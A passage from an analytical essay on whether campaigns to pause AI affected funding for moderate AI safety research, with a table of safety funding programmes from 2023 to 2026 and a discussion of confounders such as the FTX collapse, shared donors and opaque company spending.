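| 2023 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US National Science Foundation | Government and philanthropy | $20 million | Yes |
| 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce, Britain | Government | £100 million | The taskforce was; the amount came a month later |
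| 2023 | AI Safety Fund, Frontier Model Forum | Companies and philanthropy | Over $10 million | No sign of it |
| 2023 | Superalignment Fast Grants, OpenAI | Company and philanthropy | $10 million | No sign of it |
| 2024 | Safeguarded AI, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Government | £59 million | The agency existed; no sign of the programme |
| 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government | C$50 million over five years | No sign of it |
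| 2025 | Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | Philanthropy | About $40 million | The call wasn't, but the foundation had funded the field since 2015 |
| 2025 | The Alignment Project, Britain | Government, companies and philanthropy | £15 million | No sign of it |
| 2026 | The Alignment Project, enlarged | The same, with OpenAI and Microsoft | £27 million in total | No sign of it |

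Adding these amounts up year by year would be wrong because the programmes cover different periods, the last two rows overlap, and the British taskforce had wider aims than safety research. Still, governments and companies clearly became more willing to pay for safety work after early 2023.

Some of the new funding was planned before the letter appeared. The National Science Foundation had already invited proposals, but didn't announce its first awards until October 2023. A chart of funding by the date researchers received it would therefore show an increase after the letter that the letter couldn't have caused. The British government had announced its taskforce on 13 March, nine days before the letter, though campaigners might still claim some influence on the taskforce's later turn towards safety.

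The funders don't mention campaigners in their stated reasons. When OpenAI announced its grants, it said that superintelligence might arrive within ten years and that existing ways of controlling AI wouldn't be enough. The British government first presented its taskforce largely as a way to build national expertise in a valuable technology. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety long before anyone protested outside an AI company. A donor could still have privately preferred evaluators because PauseAI had alarmed him, but no major funder seems to have said so.

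Funding before and after the letter is also hard to compare. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy that had quickly become important to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022, four months before the letter, when its parent company, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt. Safety groups lost grants they were relying on. If other donors replaced those grants in 2023, total funding would have risen that year even if nobody was reacting to a campaign.

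Moderates and campaigners can also receive money from the same donor, which Haines's method doesn't handle well. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The institute has since funded safety research and supported PauseAI. A gift like this could make both kinds of group grow at the same time, which could look on a chart as if one had helped the other.

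Shared donors can lead people to associate AI safety groups with one another, even without protests. According to Transformer, outsiders now find it hard to separate AI safety from the effective altruists who funded its early work. It quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil". People who distrust a group because of its funders may do so whether it wants a pause or an audit.

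Company spending is the hardest part to measure because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety and can count the same work as safety research or ordinary product development. A rise in the announced totals may therefore partly reflect better publicity. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team less than a year later.

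### What the totals can and cannot show

Governments, foundations and AI companies all started or expanded safety research programmes while campaigns for a halt were becoming more visible. This growth in funding is evidence against the fear that the campaigns would make safety research too disreputable to support. Total funding might still have been higher without them, and a few lost grants would go unnoticed in a growing field.

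To find a positive flank effect, a researcher would need to look at which groups gained and why. If moderates gained by contrast with the campaigners, new donors who knew about the campaigners should have given most to groups that clearly differed from them. If donors gave because they feared AI itself, both moderates and campaigners should have received more money. Funders could help by recording why they approved each grant and whether a protest or an incident came up in the discussion.

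It will soon get harder to tell whether campaigns to pause AI affect funding for moderate groups. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company's shares began trading in November 2026. If some of that money goes to safety research, moderate groups could receive record funding because of a share sale. Many of the new donors would also have made their fortunes from a company that campaigners want to stop, so they might choose moderate groups even if the campaigns did not make those groups look any more moderate.
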